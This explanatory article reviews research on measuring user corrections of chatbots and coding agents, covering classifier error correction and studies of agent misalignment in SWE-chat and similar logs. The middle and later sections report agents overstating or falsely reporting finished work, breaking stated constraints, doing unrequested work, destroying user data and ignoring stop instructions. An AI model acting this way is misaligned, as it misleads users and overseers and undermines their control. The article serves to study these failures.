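Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model that is now very dated, to label the rest of LMSYS. They gave it the five categories and prompted it to quote any feedback and name the category. A script then removed quotations that didn't appear in the user's messages.

On the hand-labelled conversations, the model found 134 cases, of which 58 were right, giving a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%. When it also had to get the category right, precision fell to 28% and recall to 38%. Some of the mistakes are debatable. For example, one user asked a chatbot how it worked and then wrote, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model classified this as a request for clarification, but the human labeller classified it as a new question.

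The wording of the instructions made a big difference. When the researchers left out the categories and just asked for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, the model returned 693 passages, none of which matched the human labels. It often quoted the user's opening request, which comes before the AI has replied. Asking the model how confident it was didn't help, because it gave more than 96% of its findings the top score.

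The 43 missed cases partly offset the 76 false alarms, so the total was only a third too high even though most of the individual labels were wrong. Using this method, the same researchers found feedback in 454 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS and 485 of the first 1,000 in WildChat, and they concluded that feedback is about equally common in both. That comparison is hard to interpret because, with so many false alarms, the two figures could be close even if the true rates were not. The researchers mainly wanted examples to train models on, and noisy labels worked reasonably well for that.

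### How often users give feedback, and why

Liu and colleagues labelled every user turn after the first in 108 conversations, 74 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. The LMSYS conversations came from the earlier hand-labelled set, in which every conversation contained feedback, so they can't show how common feedback is. The WildChat conversations were a random sample.

| User turn | LMSYS turns with feedback | WildChat turns with feedback |
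|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

In WildChat this comes to 92% of the follow-up turns. I doubt that so many are corrections. Liu and colleagues give "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as an example of feedback, and by that standard nearly any request to add something would count. The paper's classifier scores also imply different totals, with feedback in 67% of turns in one test and about 25% in another. I would not use any of these numbers as a baseline for how often people correct a chatbot.

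The rise in later turns is more believable, though it doesn't mean models get worse as a conversation goes on. Users who are happy with the first answer tend to leave, so people who still want something are overrepresented in long conversations.

To find out what provokes feedback, Liu and colleagues used a classifier to collect 1,000 prompts that led to negative feedback, 1,000 that led to positive feedback and 1,000 random ones from each dataset. They scored the prompts on criteria such as specificity. In LMSYS, prompts that led to negative feedback scored 0.23 on average, compared with 0.31 for random prompts, so the way users wrote their requests may explain some of the negative feedback. In WildChat, the two averages were almost the same (0.317 and 0.314).

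Refusals don't explain much of the negative feedback. Models refused in under 3% of cases, and the rate was about the same whatever the user said next. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others, and when Liu and colleagues read some of them, they found users praising models for answering requests the models should have refused. A model could therefore get more praise and fewer complaints by breaking its company's rules.

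All of these comparisons depend on the classifier, which was GPT-4o-mini with a longer prompt that included examples. On short excerpts it was right 81% of the time, up from 41% with the older prompt. On whole conversations it was right only 42% of the time, while always answering "feedback" would have been right 67% of the time. It flagged 36% of the turns that contained feedback and 47% of those that didn't, so only 61% of the turns it flagged contained feedback. It did a little better at telling negative feedback from positive, catching 58% of the negative turns, but only 30% of the turns it called negative were negative. Errors like these tend to blur real differences between groups of prompts, so the small difference in WildChat isn't strong evidence that prompt quality doesn't matter there.

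### What the feedback was worth

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of negative feedback could improve a model. They used GPT-4o-mini, which was better than most of the models in the logs, to write new replies for 20,000 conversations in which a user had given negative feedback. In one version they gave it only the user's original request, and in the other they added the old reply and the user's feedback. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new replies. For comparison, they also trained both models on replies to random requests.

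They tested the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are harder and on average more than five times as long. These are the scores after training on WildChat conversations:

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
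| New replies to requests that drew negative feedback | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the feedback | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three methods, using the feedback gave the best scores on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench, where Vicuna ended up below its starting point. The pattern was similar with LMSYS conversations, except that Mistral didn't gain from the feedback on MT-Bench either.

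One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests, and a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Unstated wishes also matter for measurement. Liu and colleagues had a separate model score the new replies as answers to the original request, and for LMSYS the replies written with the feedback scored higher only 19% of the time. If the feedback had mostly pointed out things a careful reader would have understood from the request, those replies should usually have scored higher. So much of the feedback probably consisted of new wishes or details the user had left out. Or GPT-4o-mini may have addressed the complaint and neglected the rest of the request.

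### Newer detectors

Tests from 2026 suggest that detection is still difficult, even though models have improved greatly since GPT-4o-mini. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) uses WildChat conversations to test whether models can distinguish three kinds of follow-up. In an explicit revision, the user openly changes a requirement. In an implicit conflict, the new message clashes with an earlier requirement and the user doesn't mention it, as when someone who asked for a vegetarian menu later asks for a chicken dish. Everything else is normal dialogue. The models often mistook implicit conflicts for normal dialogue. Even when a classifier finds an implicit conflict, it is hard to decide whether to count it as a correction, because the user may have changed their mind or forgotten the earlier requirement.

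*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026) tested detectors against users' own labels of which ChatGPT replies left them dissatisfied. The English data contain 824 user messages from 107 conversations, and 17.8% of the messages came right after such a reply. Each detector ranked the messages from most to least likely to follow a bad reply, and its score was roughly its average precision going down the list. Random guessing would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, scored about 26% when given only the user's message. The best methods reached about 33%.

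Also showing GPT-5.1 the AI's reply lowered its scores to between 20% and 21%. Saito and colleagues suggest that the model mistook ordinary changes of topic for dissatisfaction. In one case, a user got advice about a search function and then pasted in a line of code. For some methods, comparing a message with the user's previous message was more useful. One user asked for an Instagram bio for a shop that sells Apple Watches, got one, and answered "SHORTER", which is hard to interpret alone but is a sharp change from a full request.

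Detectors may still need the reply, despite these results. The programmer's message about 16:9 slides looks like a new request without the turns before it. Saito and colleagues were also looking for more than corrections. Some dissatisfied users moved on to their next question without complaining, so the low scores in that study reflect both the users' silence and the models' errors.

### Correcting the rate for the classifier's errors

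To estimate the true correction rate from the number of turns a classifier flags, researchers need to know its recall (also called sensitivity) and its specificity, the share of turns without a correction that it does not flag.

The flagged turns include real corrections and false alarms, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

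true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published a formula in 1978 for estimating a true rate from the results of an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges. Suppose a judge flags 12% of turns as corrections, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. In a log of 10,000 turns, that means about 933 real corrections, of which the judge finds about 747. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,067 turns, or about 453, for a total of 1,200 flagged turns.

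Multiplying the number of flagged turns by precision and dividing by recall gives the same estimate of the number of real corrections. But precision depends on how common corrections are, because false alarms make up a larger share of flagged turns when real corrections are rarer. Precision measured on one log is therefore too high for a log with rarer corrections, even if the classifier has the same recall and false positive rate on both.

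Rare events are where the formula gets into difficulty. If only 1% of turns are corrections, the same judge flags 5.75% of turns, and most of those are false alarms. A small mistake about specificity then matters a great deal:

| Specificity used in the formula | True rate if the judge flags 12% | True rate if the judge flags 5.75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 8.1% | −0.3% |
| 0.95 | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.96 | 10.5% | 2.3% |

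If researchers check 400 turns that aren't corrections and find that the judge flagged 20 of them, they would estimate its specificity at 0.95, give or take two percentage points. That is good enough for a rough estimate of the correction rate when corrections are common, but useless when they make up 1% of turns. To reduce the uncertainty to 0.2 percentage points, the researchers would have to read about 46,000 turns.

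When something is rare enough, many of the items that even an excellent classifier flags will be false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a violation that occurs in one item per thousand. If the classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless items, about half of the items it flags are false alarms. This is likely to matter for the most serious corrections, such as a user telling an agent to stop deleting files, which are presumably much rarer than requests to fix a paragraph.

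*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments. At the specificity used, 0.968, false alarms alone would produce a rate of 3.2%, so the estimate becomes zero whenever the observed rate is lower than that. To get a margin of error, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random sample of whole papers and varying the sensitivity and specificity. With chat logs, one would sample whole conversations or, better, all of a user's conversations together, because someone who corrects an AI once is likely to do it again.

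The formula is also unreliable if the classifier is poor. Its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measures how much better the classifier is than guessing. When the denominator is close to zero, small errors in the numerator cause large errors in the result. In Liu and colleagues' test on whole conversations, the denominator would have been about −0.11, so the classifier was worse than guessing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an LLM judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of problem in a company's customer chats. If such a judge flags a problem in 10% of turns, the true figure could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's exact error rates. The judge flagged nothing in one set of chats, and no formula can recover the true rate from that result.

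### Why the error rates have to be measured again

The formula assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on new data as on the data researchers used to check it. This can easily be false when they compare two AI models.

Suppose users correct 10% of model A's replies and 12% of model B's. A makes obvious errors, and users respond "no, that's wrong", so the judge detects 80% of these corrections. B's errors are subtler, and users restate what they wanted without saying "no", so the judge detects only 60%. Its specificity is 0.95 for both models. The judge therefore flags 12.5% of turns for A and 11.6% for B. If researchers measure sensitivity only on A and use that value to adjust both results, they will estimate correction rates of 10% for A and 8.8% for B, and wrongly conclude that users correct B less often.

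Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this with real data. LLM judges marked two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge was barely better than guessing on one model's answers (0.09 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect) and clearly better on the other's (0.38). When the correction used the same error rates for both models, the corrected result in one case favoured the wrong model with high confidence. In simulations where the judge's quality differed a lot between the models, the correction made the results worse than leaving them uncorrected.

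Fiedler got more stable results from a different method, which starts with the correction rate in a hand-labelled sample and adjusts it. If the judge flags a larger share of turns in the full log than in the sample, the estimate goes up, and if it flags a smaller share, the estimate goes down. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is less reliable. This method needs new hand labels for every model, but so does checking whether the old error rates still apply.

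Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran their classifier on all of LMSYS, but they removed conversations in other languages from their hand-labelled set because their labellers didn't know those languages well enough. The 43% precision and 58% recall they report are therefore for English only. People may correct a chatbot more indirectly in Japanese, for example, and a judge that detects mainly blunt objections would then make Japanese users seem more satisfied than they are.

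A judge's error rates also go out of date. In a sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, labellers found 48 errors by the bot but only 11 cases of feedback from users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found feedback more than twice as often in the newer LMSYS chats, and suggest that people now expect more and talk to chatbots more naturally. As people change how they object, a judge tested on old conversations may miss more or fewer of their objections. The judge can also change if the company running it replaces the underlying model. Anyone comparing this year's correction rate with last year's should run the same judge on both logs and check a fresh sample from each by hand.

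## What developers' corrections show about coding agents

Coding agents are probably the best place to study user corrections at present. Some programmers publish their chat logs along with their code, the logs often include the agent's tool calls, and a failed build or a misplaced button gives users something specific to object to. Tang and colleagues found about one episode of misalignment for every 20 turns in command-line sessions, while Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back in nearly half of all turns. The two studies share some sessions, so most of the difference probably comes from how each team counted.

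### How 20,574 sessions became 16,118 episodes

Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories (software projects stored with their history of changes). Some programmers had saved their chats with a tool called SpecStory and published them. Others had agreed to public logging through a tool from Entire.io, also the source of the SWE-chat dataset. In some sessions the agent worked inside a code editor. In the rest, the programmer typed requests at the command line, where people tend to hand over larger tasks.

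The study defines misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible when the user pushes back. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, did the labelling in three stages:

1. Extraction. The model read a session and wrote a record of each episode, with a description and at least one quotation. Tang and colleagues told it to prefer precision to recall and to record only problems that had materially held the user up.
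2. Validation. The model looked at each record again, without the rest of the session, and decided whether the quotations supported the description.
3. Annotation. The model labelled what the agent had done wrong, why, how much damage it did and how the problem ended.

Extraction produced 29,896 records, and validation kept 16,118. Tang and colleagues divide the 13,778 rejected records into two kinds of false positive. In the larger group (58%), the model inferred things the log doesn't show. Typically, the agent said it would edit a file, no edit appeared in the chat, and the model recorded that the agent had done nothing. Many coding tools display file changes outside the chat, so the agent may have made the edit. In other cases, the session ended before the agent could finish, or the model's claim depended on project details that nobody had mentioned.

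In the other 42%, the model mostly applied a standard of good behaviour that the user had not expressed. For example, it might flag the agent for acting without asking first, although the user never objected. This stage removed about 5,300 records because they contained no pushback. These are false positives only under the study's definition, and some may well be silent failures.

To test whether validation was too strict, Tang and colleagues removed the list of reasons for rejection from the prompt and kept only the general criterion. The share of records that passed rose from 56% to 74%. They read 30 of the newly admitted records and judged 27 to be false positives. The looser prompt would therefore have raised the number of episodes by about a third but added very few genuine episodes.

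Human reviewers gave the finished pipeline a precision of 0.93 and a coverage rating of 1.77 out of 2, where coverage means how well it found the episodes in a session. The coverage rating is encouraging, but it isn't a measure of recall, so it doesn't show how many episodes the pipeline missed. Tang and colleagues also had to shorten long sessions to fit them into the model. When they reran 30 sessions without cuts, 82% of the episodes found in either run appeared in both.

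Reviewers found 82% of the labels accurate, but quality varied. Two human annotators agreed very well on who had fixed a problem (0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less well on how severe the damage was (0.71) and what caused it (0.65). Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern of agreement when they labelled the same episodes. In 500 sessions that Claude processed from the start, it found 362 episodes and GPT-5.4 found 340, which suggests the total doesn't depend much on the choice of model.

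### What the agents did wrong

Tang and colleagues sorted the episodes into seven forms. The shares add up to more than 100% because 30% of episodes have more than one label.

| Form | What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Broke an instruction the user had stated outright | About 38% |
| Misread intent | Filled in a loosely worded request in the wrong way | About 27% |
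| Inaccurate self-reporting | Gave a false account of its own work | 22.6% |
| Faulty implementation | Wrote code that was incorrect | 17.8% |
| Wrong project diagnosis | Misunderstood the code or the cause of a bug | 11.6% |
| Overreach | Did more than the user had asked for | 10.2% |
| Execution error | Ran a malformed command or used the wrong target | 2.9% |

These are shares of what users complained about, and users don't complain equally about every kind of problem. Someone who told the agent not to touch a file has good reason to object when it does, whereas a programmer may fix a small bug by hand in less time than it takes to describe it. Tang and colleagues make the same point and expect their data to include constraint violations and overreach more completely than minor coding errors.

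The figure for overreach could also be too low because of the extraction prompt, which told the model not to record failures in work the agent had taken on by itself, since there would be no instruction to compare it with. Overreach consists of such unrequested work. The model still recorded plenty of cases, including the slide example, but it is hard to know how many it left out.

In a typical case of inaccurate self-reporting, a user asked an agent to check item by item that a task was finished. The agent reported that all ten parts were complete and the feature worked. The user tried it and immediately got a database error caused by a missing column. In 28% of inaccurate self-reporting episodes, the agent also broke a stated constraint, for example by claiming to have met a condition it hadn't met.

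Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied these episodes more closely in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They started from 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' self-reporting records and kept 297 cases in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Because an admission alone is weak evidence, they also compared the claims with the records of the agent's work. They could classify 339 of the 395 disputed claims. For the other 56, the records didn't show what state the work had been in.

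In 69% of the classified claims, the agent overstated what it had achieved, often after doing a lot of real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project. Resolving a disputed claim took a median of three user turns and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time.

Yang and colleagues also checked 435 randomly sampled work reports from SWE-chat, this time without using the users' reactions, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of them. Tang and colleagues' command-line figures work out to only about one challenged self-report per 70 turns. The rates aren't directly comparable, because many turns don't end with a report on finished work, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most unfaithful reports go unchallenged. Some of those reports may have been harmless, since Yang and colleagues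 call a claim unfaithful if it goes beyond what the agent's records support, even if it turns out to be true.

The logs are much less informative about why agents fail. Tang and colleagues attribute 36% of episodes, the largest share, to "instruction-following failure", meaning that the agent disobeyed a clear instruction for no identifiable reason. This label describes the failure without explaining it. In another 27% of episodes, the model couldn't determine the cause, and for faulty code the figure was about half.

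The remaining causes are more useful for improving an agent. Users gave vague instructions in 15% of episodes, the agent acted before learning enough about the project in 11%, and it expanded the task in 9%. It forgot something from earlier in the conversation in 4% and followed its usual habits instead of a stated preference in 2%. Annotators often disagreed about causes, so the order of the smaller categories could easily change.

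### How much damage, and who repaired it

In 90.5% of episodes, the only visible harm was the user's wasted effort and lost trust. The agent's work damaged the code or something else in 1,372 episodes (8.5%), and nearly all of this damage was easy to reverse. Annotators found damage that was hard to reverse in only 11 episodes. In one of these, a user wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent's changes to the sign-in system destroyed existing user data. Five of the 11 affected something outside the project, such as a live service.

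Tang and colleagues point out that these figures don't establish that the agents would be equally harmless without supervision. The users in these sessions were watching, and their objections may have stopped small mistakes from becoming large ones. The logs also leave out anything that went wrong after the session. If a faulty change corrupts a company's records three weeks later, the person who discovers it may not return to the same chat to complain.

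The study found that 91.49% of visible resolutions required explicit user correction. This figure doesn't show that agents almost never correct their own mistakes.

The percentage is based on the 1,504 episodes, 9.33% of the total, where the log shows a fix. In 1,376 of them the agent fixed the problem after pushback, in 83 the user took over, and in 45 the agent corrected itself. The outcome of the other 90.67% is unknown. Users are more likely to report that something is broken than to confirm that it works, so many of those problems may have been fixed without anyone saying so.

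A bigger difficulty is that the study selected only episodes in which users pushed back. Suppose one agent makes 100 errors and fixes 80 of them before the user says anything. The user objects to the other 20, and the agent fixes 18 while the user fixes 2. A second agent makes only 20 errors but never fixes any until the user objects. The user objects to all 20, and again the agent fixes 18 and the user fixes 2. In both cases, 90% of the resolutions in the dataset would come from the agent after pushback, because the dataset would leave out the 80 errors that the first agent fixed unprompted.

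The data unexpectedly contain some self-corrections, probably because the extraction prompt required the user's correction only "if visible", so a few episodes without one passed validation. Self-correction was most common for execution errors, where it accounted for about a fifth of the visible resolutions. This makes sense because a failed command usually returns an error message, which the agent can read without waiting for the user.

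It seems reasonable to conclude only that when a user objected and the log shows a fix, the agent usually made the fix rather than the user. Even this probably overstates the agent's share of fixes, because users who give up and edit the file by hand often don't say so in the chat.

### Editors, command lines and change over time

Editor sessions had 0.132 misalignment episodes per turn, compared with 0.051 at the command line. But command-line sessions are longer, with a median of five user turns instead of three. Multiplying the rates by these medians gives roughly 0.4 episodes for a typical editor session and 0.26 for a typical command-line one, so the gap is smaller per session than per turn.

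Complaints about constraint violations are more common in command-line episodes than in editor episodes (49% compared with 32%), while complaints about faulty code are less common (8% compared with 23%). Damage at the command line more often affects the wider project (31% of damage cases, compared with 13% in editors) or an outside system (8% compared with 2%). Command-line agents do more work such as deploying software and rewriting version history, so they have more opportunities to cause this kind of damage.

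The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so these results don't show that moving an agent from an editor to the command line would make it disobey more instructions. When Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison using only SpecStory sessions, the differences shrank but stayed in the same direction. Constraint violations, for instance, appeared in 45% of SpecStory's command-line episodes.

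The probability of misalignment in a session is 52% if the previous session on the same project had an episode and 34% if it didn't. Execution errors are especially likely to recur. Among pairs of consecutive sessions that both had some misalignment, the second was about four times as likely as average to have an execution error if the first had one. An agent that uses the wrong kind of command for a computer's operating system will probably do it again if nobody changes the setup. For the other forms of misalignment, the pattern could come from a persistent fault in the agent, a difficult project, or a user who objects to more things.

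The number of episodes per user turn fell from February 2025 to April 2026. The fitted line drops by 0.000264 per day, or about 0.12 over the whole period, which is a large fall. Better models may well explain much of it, but command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per turn, also became more common in the later months. A complete switch from editors to the command line would lower the rate by about 0.08 even if no agent improved. Tang and colleagues checked their trends in the types of misalignment separately for each setting, but they report no such check for the overall rate.

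As the overall rate fell, constraint violations and inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes, while wrong diagnoses, overreach and faulty code made up a shrinking share. A category's share can rise even when its rate falls, so agents did not necessarily disobey more often. For example, if the overall rate halves from 10 episodes per 100 turns to 5, and constraint violations rise from 35% of episodes to 45%, violations still fall from 3.5 to 2.25 per 100 turns.

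The share of constraint violations rose significantly both in editors and in command-line sessions. The share of inaccurate self-reports also rose in both, but neither increase was statistically significant by itself. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards correct code, which tests can check, more effectively than it rewards honesty or following a user's particular wishes. Another possible explanation is that users who no longer spend their time reporting crashes have more attention for other faults.

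### Pushback in SWE-chat

Baumann and colleagues base their current results on the September 2026 version of SWE-chat, which is still growing. That version has almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. Entire's software saves each session with the code it produced, so researchers can tell which lines the agent wrote and which the programmer wrote.

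The sample is large but not representative. Its 589 users all chose to install a new tool and publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. Sessions that went very badly may be missing, because the log isn't published if the user abandons everything the agent produced.

To measure pushback, an LLM judge read each user prompt along with the conversation before it and chose one of four labels:

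- Correction: the user supplies missing information, clears up a misunderstanding or changes direction ("you changed the wrong file").
- Rejection: the user refuses or reverses the work without saying what to do instead ("undo that").
- Failure report: the user reports that something doesn't work ("it's still crashing").
- Non-pushback: everything else, including new tasks, questions and routine changes ("change the button color to blue").

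Interruptions, where the user stops the agent before it has finished, form a separate category. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted in another 4.5%, for a total of 50.2%. (In the first release of the data, in April, Baumann and colleagues put the total at 44%.)

The human labels behind these figures are reliable. Two researchers independently labelled 90 prompts and agreed on 80 of them (kappa 0.83). They agreed on 85 when the only question was whether a prompt was pushback (kappa 0.89). They then settled their disagreements and added the ten prompts they had used to develop the guidelines, giving them 100 labelled prompts for testing the judges.

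The judge was less reliable. Baumann and colleagues chose Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, because the judge had to read the whole session up to that point for each label, and larger models cost too much. It picked the right one of the four labels 67% of the time and correctly identified whether a prompt was pushback 79% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 74% and 83%.

Because the judge is only 79% accurate, the overall rate could be far off, depending on which mistakes the judge makes. The kappa of 0.89 implies that roughly half the hand-labelled prompts were pushback. On such a sample, a judge could reach 79% by catching 88% of the pushback and correctly passing 70% of the other prompts. The formula for correcting a classifier's errors would then lower the rate from 45.7% to 27%. If the judge instead caught 70% of the pushback and correctly passed 88% of the other prompts, the corrected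 rate would be 58%. If both figures were 79%, it would be 43%.

But people applying these definitions by hand also found pushback in about half of the 90 prompts. If those prompts were a random sample, the high rate isn't just the result of a weak judge, and the definition covers about half of what programmers type.

Despite the high pushback rate, another LLM judge gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues also found that the most common type of user is the "expert nitpicker", who has a steady goal and keeps making precise adjustments to reach it. Pushback was most frequent, at 74%, in two groups of prompts. One was work on user interfaces, where a user can see at a glance that something is in the wrong place.

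Users also reject a lot of work without saying anything that a classifier could detect. Only 59% of the code agents wrote ended up in the saved version of the project, and the largest part of the rest was code the user decided not to keep. The figure was 65% in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent writes more than 99% of the saved code, and 56% in sessions where human and agent both contributed. The pushback rate was about the same in both kinds of session, so pushback and the share of code kept evidently measure different things.

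In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tested whether an agent could have avoided the things that users push back on. They replayed 89 recorded sessions with a simulated user modelled on the real one, telling one agent to repeat the actions that the user had corrected, objected to or reversed, and another to avoid them. The agent that avoided them did better on 52 tasks and worse on 23. This is encouraging, though the scoring favours that agent because a session scores higher when the simulated user sends fewer messages. The simulation also assumes that users accepted everything they didn't object to, which is doubtful because some failures are silent.

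### Why one count is nine times the other

If users push back in 45.7% of turns, it seems strange that Tang and colleagues found only 0.051 episodes per turn at the command line. The two studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Tang and colleagues | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one | An episode, however many turns it takes | Each user prompt that pushes back |
| "On second thought, skip the tests" | Not misalignment if the agent did as asked | A correction |
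| "The tests are failing" | Counts if the quotations show that the agent failed to do what the user wanted | A failure report |
| Doubtful cases | Left out | Often included if the prompt has a word such as "wrong" or "undo" |
| Sessions | Command-line sessions from SpecStory and SWE-chat | Claude Code sessions from SWE-chat |

Counting turns instead of episodes gives a higher figure whenever a user objects more than once to the same problem, but this alone can't explain a ninefold difference. The disputed self-reports that Yang and colleagues studied took 4.3 user turns on average, and not all of those turns were objections. Even if every turn had been an objection, and other episodes were similar, 0.051 episodes per turn would mean pushback in about 22% of turns.

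The stricter standard of evidence explains some of the remaining gap. Restoring every record that failed validation would raise Tang and colleagues' total by 85%. Also counting 4.3 objections per episode would bring the command-line rate to about 0.4 per turn, close to 45.7%. But both assumptions are far too generous, because most of the rejected records that reviewers checked were false positives and many of the 4.3 turns were ordinary follow-ups. The definition of pushback must therefore also make a substantial difference.

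The most important part of the definition is probably that it counts changes of mind as corrections. Baumann and colleagues told the judge to count a prompt as a correction when the user changes "requirements/direction/scope mid-task". That suits a study of how much steering agents need, but it is too broad for measuring misalignment. Failure reports are also ambiguous, since tests can fail because of a bug that existed before the agent started work.

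The choice of sessions probably matters less, since the two samples overlap. But both studies count user turns, and users didn't write all of them. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,589 opening requests from SWE-chat's first release and discarded 871, mostly because a model had written the text or a tool had inserted it. Most of the discarded requests were plans that Claude Code had produced. An opening request can't be pushback, so counting these as user turns lowers the measured rate of pushback. If later turns also include text that users didn't write, people push back in an even larger share of the messages they write themselves.

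A third count from the same dataset falls between the other two. As a comparison group for their self-reporting cases, Yang and colleagues labelled the emotion in 849 random user messages from other SWE-chat sessions. They labelled 17.9% dissatisfied and 71.7% neutral. Much of what Baumann and colleagues count as pushback is therefore probably calm, like their example of a user who points out that "actually the API uses POST not GET".

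## Repeated corrections and ignored stop instructions

An agent's mistake is harder to excuse when the user has already corrected it once. The programmer in the slide exchange hadn't said which format they wanted, so the agent had some excuse for guessing. After they asked for the whole presentation in 16:9, the vagueness of the original request would no longer excuse switching the file to 4:3 again.

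A user who repeats a correction still wants what they first asked for, so a change of mind is unlikely to explain the correction. But they can be wrong, for instance if they keep insisting that 9,791 isn't a prime number. Repeated instructions are better evidence of misalignment than repeated factual objections, because users usually have the right to decide what the agent should do. Orders to stop are the clearest case, because they leave little to interpret and take no skill to obey.

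### Why users interrupt agents

A single order to stop is weak evidence that an agent did something wrong, because users interrupt agents for many reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

Experienced users are more likely to let the agent run without approving its actions. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, so the user can refuse a bad command before it runs. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions do so over 40% of the time. Without approvals, a user has to interrupt the agent to stop a bad command, so a log with a larger share of experienced users may contain more interruptions even if the model is the same.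 The Decoder read the same study as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often, which is also defensible because the increase is only four percentage points.

Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. These were the common ones:

| Why the user interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
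| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or deploying | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

The last three reasons, which account for 19% of interruptions, don't suggest that the agent was at fault. The largest group combines users who corrected the agent with users who added something they had left out, so it doesn't show how often the agent was to blame. "Excessive" might include doing more than the user asked, but slowness alone isn't misalignment. Anthropic doesn't list the reasons for the remaining 32%. Privacy restrictions also kept its researchers from reading the conversations to check how Claude had sorted the interruptions.

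Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions probably reflects real improvement, though the average would also fall if staff wrote clearer requests, started shorter sessions or paid less attention. Neither this figure nor the table distinguishes a first interruption from a repeated one.

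### What counts as a repeated correction

A repeated correction is a correction or stop instruction that the user has to give again because the AI didn't comply the first time. To identify one in a log, a researcher has to establish four things:

1. The user corrected the agent or told it to stop.
2. The instruction was still in force. The user hadn't withdrawn it, and it covered what the agent did next.
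3. After receiving the instruction, the agent acted against it. If the instruction was to delete temporary files before finishing, then finishing without deleting them counts.
4. The user gave the instruction again, in the same words or different ones.

When an agent breaks a rule from the user's opening request, it commits a constraint violation, the most common form of misalignment in Tang and colleagues' data. The violation leads to a repeated correction only if the agent breaks the rule again after the user objects.

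Searching a log for similar messages isn't enough to show that an agent ignored instructions. A nervous user may type "stop" three times in five seconds, before the agent could react. Another user may report the same crash four times because the agent tries to fix it each time and fails. That is a serious problem, but it shows a lack of ability rather than disregard for instructions.

Existing categories of failure don't always make this distinction. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaviour in coding agents, puts failing to incorporate the user's feedback in the same category as leaving out details and editing too much. It has a separate category for agents stuck in a loop, such as those that keep failing to fix their own errors.

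The fourth condition excludes silent failures. Researchers can find some of them by comparing the instruction with the agent's later actions. They should count these failures separately, because otherwise the same agent would look worse with a user who watches closely than with one who doesn't.

### Measuring what happens after a stop

The simplest measure is the repeat rate, the share of first stop instructions that the user had to repeat. Suppose a log contains 200 first stop instructions. In 10 cases the user shut the program down immediately afterwards, and in 30 of the other 190 the user had to repeat the instruction. Excluding the 10 shutdowns, the repeat rate is 30 out of 190, or 15.8%. If none of those 10 users would have needed to repeat the instruction, the rate for all 200 is 15%, and if all of them would have, it is 20%.

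The users in those 10 cases may have had the most serious complaints, since they shut down the program. When Baumann and colleagues read the 50 SWE-chat sessions with the lowest success ratings, they found that one of the most common failures was an interruption that ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful, which a repeat rate would not count as a repeat.

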